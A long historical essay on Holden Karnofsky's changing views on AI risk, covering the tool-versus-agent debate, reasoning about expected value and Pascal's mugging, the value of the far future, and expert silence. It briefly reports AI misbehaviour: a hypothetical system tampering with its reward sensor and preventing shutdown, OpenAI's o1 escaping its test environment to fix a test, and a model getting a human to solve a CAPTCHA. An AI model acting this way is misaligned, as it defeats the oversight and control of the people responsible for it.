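Others told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He disagreed with both claims. He thought people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and get a better tool.

He was especially bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent. One paper that its supporters recommended to him defined an AI as a system with goals, which assumed the point in dispute. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI had not been the obvious answer to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other leading AI researchers either, and that many people had proposed different "obvious" solutions. This is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it doesn't address whether the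 idea is right.

### Could a tool help make agents safe?

Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI might be so good at solving the problem of Friendliness that all previous work on the problem would become irrelevant. People could inspect the tool's reasoning and predictions. They could also ask it what would happen if an agent pursued a particular goal, and find mistakes before building the agent. This was his answer to the danger of launching an all-powerful agent without experimenting first.

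Yudkowsky said this did not remove the need for specialists in Friendly AI. Tools and agents would both need a model of the world and some grasp of what their users wanted, and someone would have to judge whether a given design was safe. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in selling oranges could not help to sell bananas. He argued that if a machine could reliably answer "What AI should we build?", its makers would already have solved most of the problem.

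That last point is a strong objection to the hope that a tool would make earlier safety work worthless, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that a tool would reduce the risk. Even predictions that are only fairly reliable could reveal some disastrous goals in time. Yudkowsky did not argue that tools were as dangerous as agents, and he left open that a tool might be the best design.

### The pressure to remove the person

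Even if tools are possible and safer, people may not stick to them. Tallinn argued in 2011 that groups with competing tools would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist, but thought that the first reckless person to switch on such a tool would probably win anyway. In 2012 he added that programmers who ignored obvious dangers in a race for power would also ignore any theory of Friendliness. This argument is a reason to doubt the Institute's usefulness, but it doesn't show that people would stick to tools.

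The pseudonymous writer Gwern later developed the case that tool AIs are unstable in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic half of the argument does not assume that anyone is reckless. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision. Speeding up the program can then never make the whole process more than twice as fast. If the program's half becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 55% of what it was, and the reviewer now takes up about 91% of it. The owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI improves.

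The reviewer may also stop being useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the computer and chose between its suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

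Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only report, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps. For example, a system that can pick which examples to learn from needs fewer of them. DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the moves in human games. AlphaGo then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

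This undermines what Karnofsky told Tallinn about how superhuman programs arise. But Gwern uses "agent" broadly, to cover a network that chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a question, whereas Karnofsky meant a system that carries out its plans in the world. A program that learned Go by playing itself can still be used only to suggest moves to a human player. Agent-like training therefore makes tools in Karnofsky's sense less natural without ruling them out. Gwern also mentions a rival view, that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency, and accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift to agents.

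A short post called *Tools want to become agents* adds a different reason. It grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, who later joined Open Philanthropy. If someone asks a tool how best to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A cautious owner can refuse, but must then accept a plan that the tool ranks lower.

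### Why the objection lost weight by 2016

Karnofsky gave three reasons for changing his mind in his 2016 account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Two were things he had learned about how people were building AI, and the third was what experts were and were not saying.

One empirical update concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and learns to behave in ways that bring more of it. Karnofsky thought this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. A system trained this way can learn directly what to do in each situation. It need not first produce a list of options and predicted outcomes, so programmers may have no such list to show a person.

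The other empirical update concerned deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and it can be extremely hard to tell how they produce a given result. Karnofsky had expected that programmers could usually make an algorithm's workings transparent. If they can't, a tool may still give an answer, but nobody can be confident that its summary describes the real calculation. Progress in AI had supported Yudkowsky's view on this question.

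Karnofsky said he had recognised both possibilities before but had thought them unlikely. He attributed his change of mind partly to other people's excitement about these methods. He still thought tools had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

The social update came after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014, when Karnofsky saw no AI or machine-learning researcher criticise the book with an argument like his own. This mattered to him because the distinction between tools and agents had been both an argument about AI and his best guess at why experts had ignored the Institute. Friends in technical fields had often found the idea of tool AI intuitive, which encouraged him to think that experts had the same objection in mind.

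The researchers' silence was good evidence against Karnofsky's guess about what they thought, but much weaker evidence against the distinction itself. He was coming to believe that most of them had not thought much about the dangers of advanced AI. If so, they might have failed to mention a good argument because they had never considered the question. He still took their silence as a reason to doubt that the distinction mattered at all. By his own account, the change in how he read experts' views was the most important factor overall, more important than what he had learned about machine learning.

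Karnofsky gave up the distinction gradually. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) cited his 2012 post and still listed the distinction as a major uncertainty, because people could lose control of an advanced AI in the way Bostrom feared only if it worked as an agent, and other powerful tools might come first and change the situation. In 2012, Karnofsky had treated this possibility as a reason not to support the Institute's work. By 2015, GiveWell thought that with so much at stake, such extreme uncertainty favoured preparing for the danger.

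When Karnofsky announced the new priority in May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described accidents mainly in terms of systems that pursue goals. DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games by using the score as its reward. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, might learn to get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off. Karnofsky still thought that only some kinds of AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe by accident. He had previously used this distinction as a reason to expect safe systems, and he now used it to identify dangerous ones.

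If he had still believed in 2016 that AGI would arrive as a tool whose reasoning people could read, his case for worrying about accidents and funding technical research to prevent them would have been much weaker. But the announcement also highlighted misuse, and in 2011 he had himself described the danger of a tool that designs weapons for its owner. His new view of AI design was therefore probably necessary for the emphasis on value alignment, but AI might have remained a priority without it.

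### What language models did to the argument

Neither side in 2012 described anything much like a large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Such a model has no explicit utility function of the kind the Institute expected, and no prediction formula that its programmers wrote and understand. But it does resemble the system Karnofsky sketched in one respect, since both are powerful predictors that work from a fixed body of data larger than any person could read.

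For their first few years of wide use, language models mostly answered questions and drafted text for people to use or discard. This supports Karnofsky on an important point, because systems with very general knowledge became useful before anyone could trust them to act alone, as GiveWell had thought plausible in 2015. The models also learned a great deal from fixed data, which counts against the strongest version of Gwern's claim that tools would be much less intelligent than agents.

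The boundary between tools and agents was still less secure than Karnofsky had hoped. Gwern had thought it was mostly a theoretical possibility that a tool might contain something like an agent. Then OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. People write text in pursuit of goals, so a system that predicts such text well can also produce plans and role-play someone carrying them out.

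By 2026, AI companies had built language models into agents that write and run software, use other programs and work through long tasks. The basic design is close to Tallinn's "master" program, in which ordinary code prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. Companies have also used reinforcement learning to make models better at such work. Karnofsky was right that people could use a very capable model just for advice, but many also wanted models to act, as Tallinn and Gwern had expected.

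*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers intend it. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. In another, an OpenAI model devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

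In both examples, models pursued a goal in ways their makers had not planned. But people had given both systems a task and some means of acting, so the examples are better evidence about how agents behave than about whether a system that only answers questions will become an agent. They also don't refute Karnofsky's main safety claim, that a person can reject a plan a model only displays but may not get that chance if the model can act.

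Nobody has yet seen the full case he described, in which a tool far more intelligent than humans in every way solves the problem of making agents safe. Companies built agents without waiting for such a tool. Some of their practice does resemble a more modest suggestion from 2012, that people might let an AI collect data with less and less supervision, dropping particular human checks once experience had shown they were unnecessary. A programmer who lets a coding agent run more kinds of command without asking is doing much the same thing. How safe this is depends on whether the programmer had been reading the agent's requests or approving them all out of habit.

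## Small probabilities and the value of the far future, 2011 to 2014

Supporters of the Singularity Institute replied that if humanity's survival was at stake, even a tiny chance of success made the Institute a good investment. This reply did not require them to win any of the arguments about AI. Karnofsky had complained about this kind of reasoning in blog comments in 2010, and by 2012 he had a mathematical argument against it. By the summer of 2014 he had a general method for choosing causes and had written down how much weight he gave to future people.

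### Why rough estimates mislead

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A donation with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. Karnofsky was happy for donors to aim for the highest expected value. But in a GiveWell blog post of 18 August 2011, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, he argued against multiplying a few rough guesses together and treating the answer as the expected value.

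The post grew partly out of a disagreement about deworming, the treatment of parasitic worms. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities, had recommended a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. A well-known estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for roughly a year of healthy life. Crouch calculated that this would rise only to about $4.60 if the charity wasted the rest of its money, so donors did not need to look into its other spending. Karnofsky thought Crouch trusted the $3.40 estimate far too much. GiveWell soon found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid, which Karnofsky reported in a follow-up GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

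Karnofsky explained his alternative with restaurant and beer reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat claims about charities in the same way, starting from what is normal and departing from it only as far as the evidence justified.

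### The adjustment

Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the values of the actions open to a donor follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of s². This is the donor's prior, which is what the donor believes before seeing any estimate. Someone then estimates the value of one action as E. The error in this estimate follows another bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of t².

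By Bayes's rule, the probability of each possible true value v is proportional to how common that value is in the prior, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the estimate E:

exp(−v² / 2s²) × exp(−(E − v)² / 2t²)

The product is also a bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. The peak comes where v²/s² + (E − v)²/t² is smallest, which happens when v/s² = (E − v)/t². Solving for v gives

adjusted value = E × s² / (s² + t²)

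The donor can take the estimate almost literally if its error is small compared with the spread of the prior, but if the error is large, the adjusted estimate stays close to 0, the value of an average action.

Karnofsky measured value in units of the prior's standard deviation, so that s = 1. He then considered a claim so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the claimed value, and so set t equal to E. The formula becomes E / (E² + 1), which is just under 1/E when E is large.

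| Claimed value E | Adjusted value if t = 1 | Adjusted value if t = E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.01 |

In the last column, larger claims are worth less after adjustment. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the error grows as fast as the claim, since with a fixed error a larger claim is always worth more. The assumption suits a stranger's wild assertion, but it gives an odd result when nobody knows how likely a project is to work and everyone agrees on how many people it would help. If the number of people doubles, the claim and its error both double, and the adjusted value roughly halves.

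Better evidence can make a large claim more credible. In the follow-up post, Karnofsky extended the model to several independent lines of evidence. If ten estimates all come to 10, each with an independent error of 10, the variance of their average is a tenth of a single estimate's, and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With a hundred such estimates, the adjusted value is 5. Karnofsky was therefore asking for more investigation as well as more caution.

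His adjustment also helps with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be one whose estimate is too high. Karnofsky did not mention the curse, but Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) discusses his post as a proposed solution to it, together with an article by Muehlhauser.

### Pascal's mugging

The puzzle Karnofsky most wanted to solve was Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky invented it in a blog post, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by hands over five dollars. The passer-by thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the mugger can always name a number of victims so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, it outweighs the five dollars. The name refers to Pascal's wager, which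 argues for believing in God because the reward may be infinite, though the mugging needs only very large finite numbers.

Heavily discounting the mugger's claim, a natural response, can still leave the passer-by with a reason to pay. Suppose the mugger claims that paying will do a million units of good, and the passer-by thinks there is a 99.99% chance that this is nonsense. The remaining 0.01% chance is still worth 100 units, so the passer-by should pay. With Karnofsky's adjustment, the same claim is worth about a millionth of a unit. He thought a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, because ordinary experience makes it more plausible.

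He trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He wrote that even if someone found a flaw in the mathematics, he would probably still oppose taking such estimates literally until they also answered his informal objections. One was that a person who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should not walk past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives. Another was that charities would have no reason to be open about their work if donors rewarded them for theoretical estimates alone.

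### The objection from fat tails

The formula's results depend largely on the bell curve, which allows almost no extreme values. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, accepted that donors should adjust their estimates but disputed the shape of Karnofsky's prior. In the comments on GiveWell's 2011 post, he argued that neither the bell curve nor the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was right for the mugging. Karnofsky answered that a log-normal prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on it.

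*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky's two posts, takes the objection much further. Under his bell curve, an action ten standard deviations better than average is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. The essay quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones. A bell curve would make such large differences almost impossible.

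Shulman also argued that the bell curve led to an absurd conclusion, in what he called a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must do an immense amount of good per dollar. The bell curve rules out charities that good. Someone who accepted it would therefore have to conclude, just from a view about how much charities differ, that humanity was almost certainly doomed or bound to stagnate.

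The essay gives an example of a fatter-tailed prior, which makes extreme values rare but not nearly impossible. In the example, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the share of charities that save at least a given number is inversely proportional to that number raised to the power of 1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second level is a hundred times higher but a thousand times rarer, so its rarity outweighs its size by only a factor of ten. A moderate amount of good evidence could make up for that.

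In a passage the essay quotes, Karnofsky said the crucial question was whether the probability of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does not, the prior's average is infinite and the strange conclusions of the mugging return. He thought any reasonable prior would pass this test, and that his main conclusions would then hold. The example shows that passing the test is not enough, because a prior can pass and still make the penalty for a large claim small enough to overcome.

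So the objection works against the result that bigger claims are worth less, but not against the more modest lesson that donors should discount a badly supported estimate, by an amount that depends on a prior nobody can measure. Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the essay's title and always had. He thought the adjustment ruled out only a charity that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for its impact.

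### "But if there's even a chance"

In the 2012 critique, Karnofsky called the argument from a tiny probability a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two posts. He thought this issue explained many of the differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of the Institute.

He also pointed out that the most prominent people associated with the Institute rejected the argument too. He cited comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky and an interview Yudkowsky had given to the mathematician John Baez. Yudkowsky later said he had invented the mugging to illustrate a fallacy. He thought people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities at all. In his view, some ways of reducing the risk had at least a moderate chance of working, and someone who says the probability does not matter has stopped paying attention to the facts.

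Both sides therefore agreed about the mugging but disagreed about how likely the Institute was to do good. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk at the Singularity Summit that research on AI risk saved about eight living people per dollar. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* compares this with about $1,000 per life for good international aid. Even if future people counted for nothing, and assuming Salamon's figure was either right or completely wrong, aid would be the better use of money only if the chance that she was right was below about one in 8,000. Karnofsky could still reject the figure because so little evidence supported it, but he had to argue about that evidence rather than dismiss the whole field by naming a fallacy.

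In 2011, Amodei doubted that the choice between aid and existential risk would come up much in practice. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. For the others, he thought the decision depended on whether anyone could do anything useful yet. If someone could, he was confident that a detailed calculation would favour doing it, and otherwise he saw nothing to calculate.

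Both men's views implied that the way to make the case for AI risk was to learn more about it. Karnofsky could keep his rule against Pascal's mugging and still prioritise AI, as he did in 2016, when he judged the risk too probable for the rule to apply.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky never expected donors to put numbers into the formula. He thought they usually had no good way of measuring the prior or the error, and that an honest intuition was often more accurate than a formula that left out most of the information. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (June 2014), he tried to describe how he made decisions instead.

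Sequence thinking breaks a decision into questions, takes the best guess on each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of eventually colonising space. A careful sequence thinker might cut the estimate for the vaccine charity by 50% for exaggerated evidence and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. They might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and another 95% because vaccine charities have a better record.

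These cuts reduce the first estimate to a quarter of its original value and the second to 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other charity's, and a guess about all the people who might ever live in space can easily be that large.

In cluster thinking, a person looks at which way each of the same considerations points, and limits the weight of each according to its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive further investigation. The speculative calculation about space becomes one weak point in that charity's favour, while the vaccine charity has several stronger ones. Under this method, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky also required arguments to be more robust when their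 conclusions were stranger.

He gave several reasons for expecting better decisions this way. A long argument can fail because of one wrong step. The economist Robin Hanson had justified his decision to have his body frozen after death with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of one was 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had forgotten an eleventh, his calculation was useless. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk man who has thought of what seems an excellent reason to jump from a height. Asking him to adjust his probabilities won't help, because he would use the same impaired judgement. He needs a rule that stops him from acting on strange arguments, however good they seem.

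Robert Wiblin, a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, thought the rule had an absurd result of its own. Suppose a donor who rates charities out of five believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. A space charity gets five for its potential but loses overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than the donor believed. The charity still gets five and still loses. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often than sequence thinking, but goes wrong in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky replied that the donor might be right not to react to the discovery, even if the aim was to maximise expected value.

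Beckstead tested a formal version that Karnofsky had published as a supplement, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. It combined different models of the world by weighting them much as the 2011 formula weighted the prior and the estimate. Beckstead took one model that put an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that put it at 10,000, give or take 100. This method gave a combined value of about 1,089. But if the models are competing descriptions of the world, the second implies that the value is far from 1,000, and someone who thinks them equally likely should expect 5,500. The method gives the second model much less weight because it is slightly less precise, even though both are very precise.

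This is a serious fault in the formal model, though Beckstead liked much about the informal method. His main worry about the informal method was rationalisation, because a person with ten arguments for a view can see one refuted, point to the other nine and never reconsider.

Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas that conventional wisdom would suppress. He recommended using it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final decision. He also admitted that he had several times underrated an argument because he hadn't realised how much work had gone into it. For example, effective altruists who focused on the long-term future had a view about which global catastrophic risks were the most worrying, and he had at first taken it for a naive chain of logic.

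That admission came two years after the critique of the Institute and two years before the new priority. Because the method gives an argument more weight as people investigate it, Karnofsky had a way to change his mind. The method also let a large funder back causes whose justifications contradicted one another. He thought it reasonable to bet on a promising new idea that was probably wrong in its current form, as long as the bet would help people test and improve it.

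### The moral value of the far future

GiveWell's readers often asked Karnofsky what he thought about future generations. In an edited email exchange from early 2014 (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), he admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" on the subject. He said this was because his views were hard to explain, not because of public relations. He explained them that July in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future*. He was speaking for himself but expected most of his staff to agree with most of it.

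Karnofsky broadly accepted that most of the good people do today may come from its effects on future generations. Life had improved enormously over the past few hundred years, and the people who contributed to this had helped later generations more than their own. He thought this would probably continue. This view made him more interested in causes other than aid to poor people in developing countries, such as scientific research and global catastrophic risks. Without it, he wrote, he would probably have favoured that aid, and he would have been far more interested in animal welfare.

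This is the clearest evidence from before 2016 that the far future affected his choice of causes. It concerns broad categories, though, and he wrote it before he saw AI as an outstanding cause. It also describes an old conviction, since he had told readers in 2010 that he "definitely" valued future generations. It can help explain why GiveWell Labs was looking at catastrophic risks at all, but not why AI later moved to the top of the list.

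He gave "only limited weight" to the astronomical waste argument, as he did to any fragile argument that produced an enormous number. He could find no obvious flaw in Bostrom's logic, but the argument depends on specific predictions about a distant future in which humanity colonises space, and he thought those predictions rested on little except speculation.

Karnofsky also did not think the argument would settle what to fund, even if he accepted it completely. People often told him that a donor who cares about the far future must work on preventing catastrophes. He answered that a donor who sees no clearly good way to make an enormous difference may do best by making a small and reliable one. In his view, people who worked on immediate problems, such as the developers of the steam engine, had done far more for later generations than people who acted on theories about the distant future.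 He thought that tangible work teaches people more, and that healthier and richer societies are better able to deal with catastrophes.

The part about catastrophes is the weakest. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* roughly estimates how much aid could help the far future by speeding up progress. Suppose a country of 100 million people brings the colonisation of space forward by one month. Saving one person there brings it forward by about 0.8 billionths of a year. Because galaxies last so long, losing a year would waste only as much of the universe as a one in several billion chance of extinction. Saving one life for $1,000 would then do as much for the far future as lowering the risk of extinction by about one part in a billion billion. Almost any serious attempt to prevent extinction should do better than that.

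Karnofsky could reply that he was thinking of how aid makes the world safer, which the calculation leaves out. But economic growth may also speed up dangerous technologies, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if distributing bed nets were the best way to make humanity safer. His argument is more persuasive as a reason for uncertainty than as a defence of any particular charity, and he mainly used it to argue for uncertainty. He still thought catastrophic risks were a promising area, because philanthropists were well suited to causes whose benefits are spread over many people and long periods, and few of them were working on this one. But he didn't think anyone knew enough in 2014 to call it clearly the most important cause. He added that GiveWell would be more willing to take bold positions as it became better informed.

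### The conversations of early 2014

Karnofsky had tested these ideas on the people most likely to disagree, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, in a conversation about existential risk on 16 January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the other two edited. The full transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) opens with Yudkowsky remarking that he hadn't seen Karnofsky say much in public about existential risk. Muehlhauser had previously tried to guess Karnofsky's views and got them wrong. Karnofsky said that the right focus was global catastrophic risks in general, and that arguing over the two terms would be rather silly.

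One part of the conversation reappears in the July essay. Karnofsky had always thought it was a mistake to conclude from the value of the future that people should focus on preventing catastrophes. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser told him that Bostrom had never meant to argue this. Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk would seem to include even permanent economic stagnation. If so, almost anything that makes people healthier, richer or more capable might count as reducing existential risk.

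This brought the two sides closer, but it made Bostrom's advice much less useful to a donor. Brian Tomasik, another writer on effective altruism, commented that "minimise existential risk" becomes almost trivial if the term just means a bad future. He thought Bostrom's essay still made the important point that progress matters to the far future only by making it better, not by making it arrive sooner.

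The two men also suggested that the greatest benefit of giving to GiveWell's top charities might have been raising GiveWell's profile and helping it learn. Karnofsky agreed that this was possible and said it would not be luck, because good side effects of this kind often came from doing something well.

### Beckstead's argument and the extinction multiplier

Beckstead joined in by email later that year and published extracts as *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He thought Karnofsky was making the case for the far future look more dependent on controversial ethics than it was.

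The usual case for prioritising the far future seems to require that creating a new life is as good as saving an existing one, or at least some fixed fraction as good. Many people reject this, but Beckstead had argued in his doctoral dissertation that the case does not depend on it. Suppose that mismanaged climate change or a slightly flawed AI made the future 1% worse forever. If civilisation becomes large enough, that loss could outweigh any short-term concern, even for someone who sees no value in adding people to the world. Either way, the same people or others like them will live in that future, and their lives will go worse than they could have.

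Karnofsky accepted the argument as it applied to the far future, but not as it applied to existential risk. He thought someone who wanted to make the future 1% better might do just as well by improving the world in general, for example with malaria nets. He thought he would still need to accept the premise about creating lives before he could believe that everything depends on whether humanity survives to colonise the stars. Beckstead agreed that his argument made broad improvement look better compared with preventing doomsday. Yudkowsky asked how a malaria charity could make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky suggested that a 1% better world might handle the arrival of a radically new technology 1% better, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

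Beckstead also told Karnofsky that his position was closer to Bostrom's than he realised, and closer to it than to that of 99.9% of the population. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that caring a lot about the far future was fairly mainstream, since many people support scientific research for that reason, and that people used Bostrom's essay to defend a much stronger view. He thought that treating the prevention of extinction as equal to saving about five times the current population led to most of the same conclusions. With 7 billion people alive, that would be 35 billion lives, far fewer than might exist if humanity colonised space.

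He believed existential risks other than climate change got little attention because the people who would benefit from reducing them were too scattered to organise. He did not think the neglect came from setting this extinction multiplier at five instead of some huge number.

As a test, Beckstead suggested refuges, which are shelters where a group of people could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. Before doing the calculation, he said that refuges would be "obviously dumb" with a multiplier of 5, and that only someone with a view like his own would find them interesting.

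1. With 10 billion people and a multiplier of 5, preventing extinction is worth 50 billion lives.
2. The risk of extinction is 1%, and a refuge removes a thousandth of it, so the risk falls by 1 in 100,000.
3. On average the refuge therefore saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives.
4. It costs $1 billion, which comes to $2,000 for each life-equivalent.

That cost of $2,000 per life-equivalent was in the same range as good international aid, and Beckstead withdrew his claim. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* assumes that about $100 million of work on asteroids ruled out a one in a million chance of extinction in a world of 10 billion people. With Karnofsky's multiplier, that also comes to $2,000 per life-equivalent.

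The price in the refuge calculation depends on the multiplier and on how much of the risk a refuge would remove. If only people alive at the time count, the multiplier is 1 and the price rises to $10,000. One reader preferred a multiplier between 100 and 1,000, which would lower the price to between $100 and $10. But if a refuge removed only a millionth of the risk instead of a thousandth, the price with Karnofsky's multiplier would be $2 million, and nobody had measured how much risk a refuge would remove. After studying refuges, Beckstead's best guess was that they would work less well than he had assumed, and this view did not depend on the multiplier.

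Even then, Karnofsky would not have decided on price alone. He told Beckstead that he could find no more holes in this way of modelling the far future, but would still cap its influence and give it moderate weight. Beckstead was not sure that anyone could avoid the underlying bet. An investor who shorts Apple shares is in effect betting against a hugely successful new product, even without having thought about one. Likewise, a donor who turns down a refuge or a project on AI risk is betting that it would not reduce the danger by much.

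## Reading the silence of experts, 2013 to 2015

Cluster thinking gives a lot of weight to what well-informed people believe, and in 2012 hardly anyone with credentials in AI had endorsed the Singularity Institute's argument. Karnofsky took the experts' silence as strong evidence against it. In a 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had assumed that the more important a topic was, the more likely it was that some community knew it deeply and had the credentials to show for it. The Institute's staff did not seem to be that community, so he concluded that the real experts worked elsewhere, had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to reply.

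By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field specialised in AI's risks, and that AI researchers had mostly ignored the subject without good reasons to dismiss it. He considered this his most important change of mind about AI.

### What silence can show

Bayes's rule shows how much the meaning of experts' silence depended on whether they had examined the argument. They may have refuted it, agreed with it after examining it, or never examined it. Karnofsky published no figures, so those used here are illustrative. Experts who refuted the argument stay silent 90% of the time, because they see no point in answering a fringe group, while those who examined it and agreed stay silent only 10% of the time. Those who never examined it also stay silent 90% of the time, though a few endorse it anyway.

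Before we take the silence into account, the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed. The "2012" columns start with a 10% chance that experts never looked, in line with Karnofsky's assumptions at the time. The "2015" columns start with 80%, closer to his later view.

| Possibility | Chance of silence | 2012, before | 2012, after | 2015, before | 2015, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have refuted the argument | 90% | 45% | 75% | 10% | 11% |
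| Experts have examined it and agree | 10% | 45% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Experts have not looked | 90% | 10% | 17% | 80% | 88% |
| The argument is flawed | | 50% | 83% | 50% | 55% |

The last row adds the chance of a refutation to half the chance that nobody looked.

Experts are equally likely to be silent whether they have refuted the argument or never looked at it, so their silence isn't evidence for one over the other. In the 2012 columns, refutation is 4.5 times as likely as neglect both before and after taking the silence into account. Silence only makes it less likely that experts agree with the argument. This greatly weakens the argument if experts have probably looked at it, but has very little effect if they probably haven't.

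Karnofsky therefore had to find out what researchers had thought about. In the example, learning that they had neglected the question would only bring the chance of a flaw back to about 50%, the estimate based on the argument's merits alone, so it would not show that the argument was right.

Some experts had examined the long-term future of AI. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, set up a panel of leading researchers to do so. One group reviewed earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel wanted more research on how to verify the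 behaviour of complex systems, but also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

This comes close to the hidden expert judgement that Karnofsky imagined. But the interim report gave the panel's conclusion with hardly any of its reasoning. The panel urged scientists to explain why they were comfortable, but the report did not include that explanation. It did mention that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Some experts had looked at the question, but they left little reasoning for anyone else to check.

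### San Francisco and the first interviews

Karnofsky's view began to shift noticeably after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the topics that worried MIRI, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. This suggested that lack of interest or fear for their reputations might explain the experts' silence. But the evidence was second-hand and came from his own friends, so it could not rule out a good counterargument that none of them had heard.

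In January 2014 GiveWell Labs began a shallow investigation, its term for a quick first look at a cause. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst, interviewed three senior computer scientists over the next few months. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford who advised GiveWell, joined him for the first two interviews.

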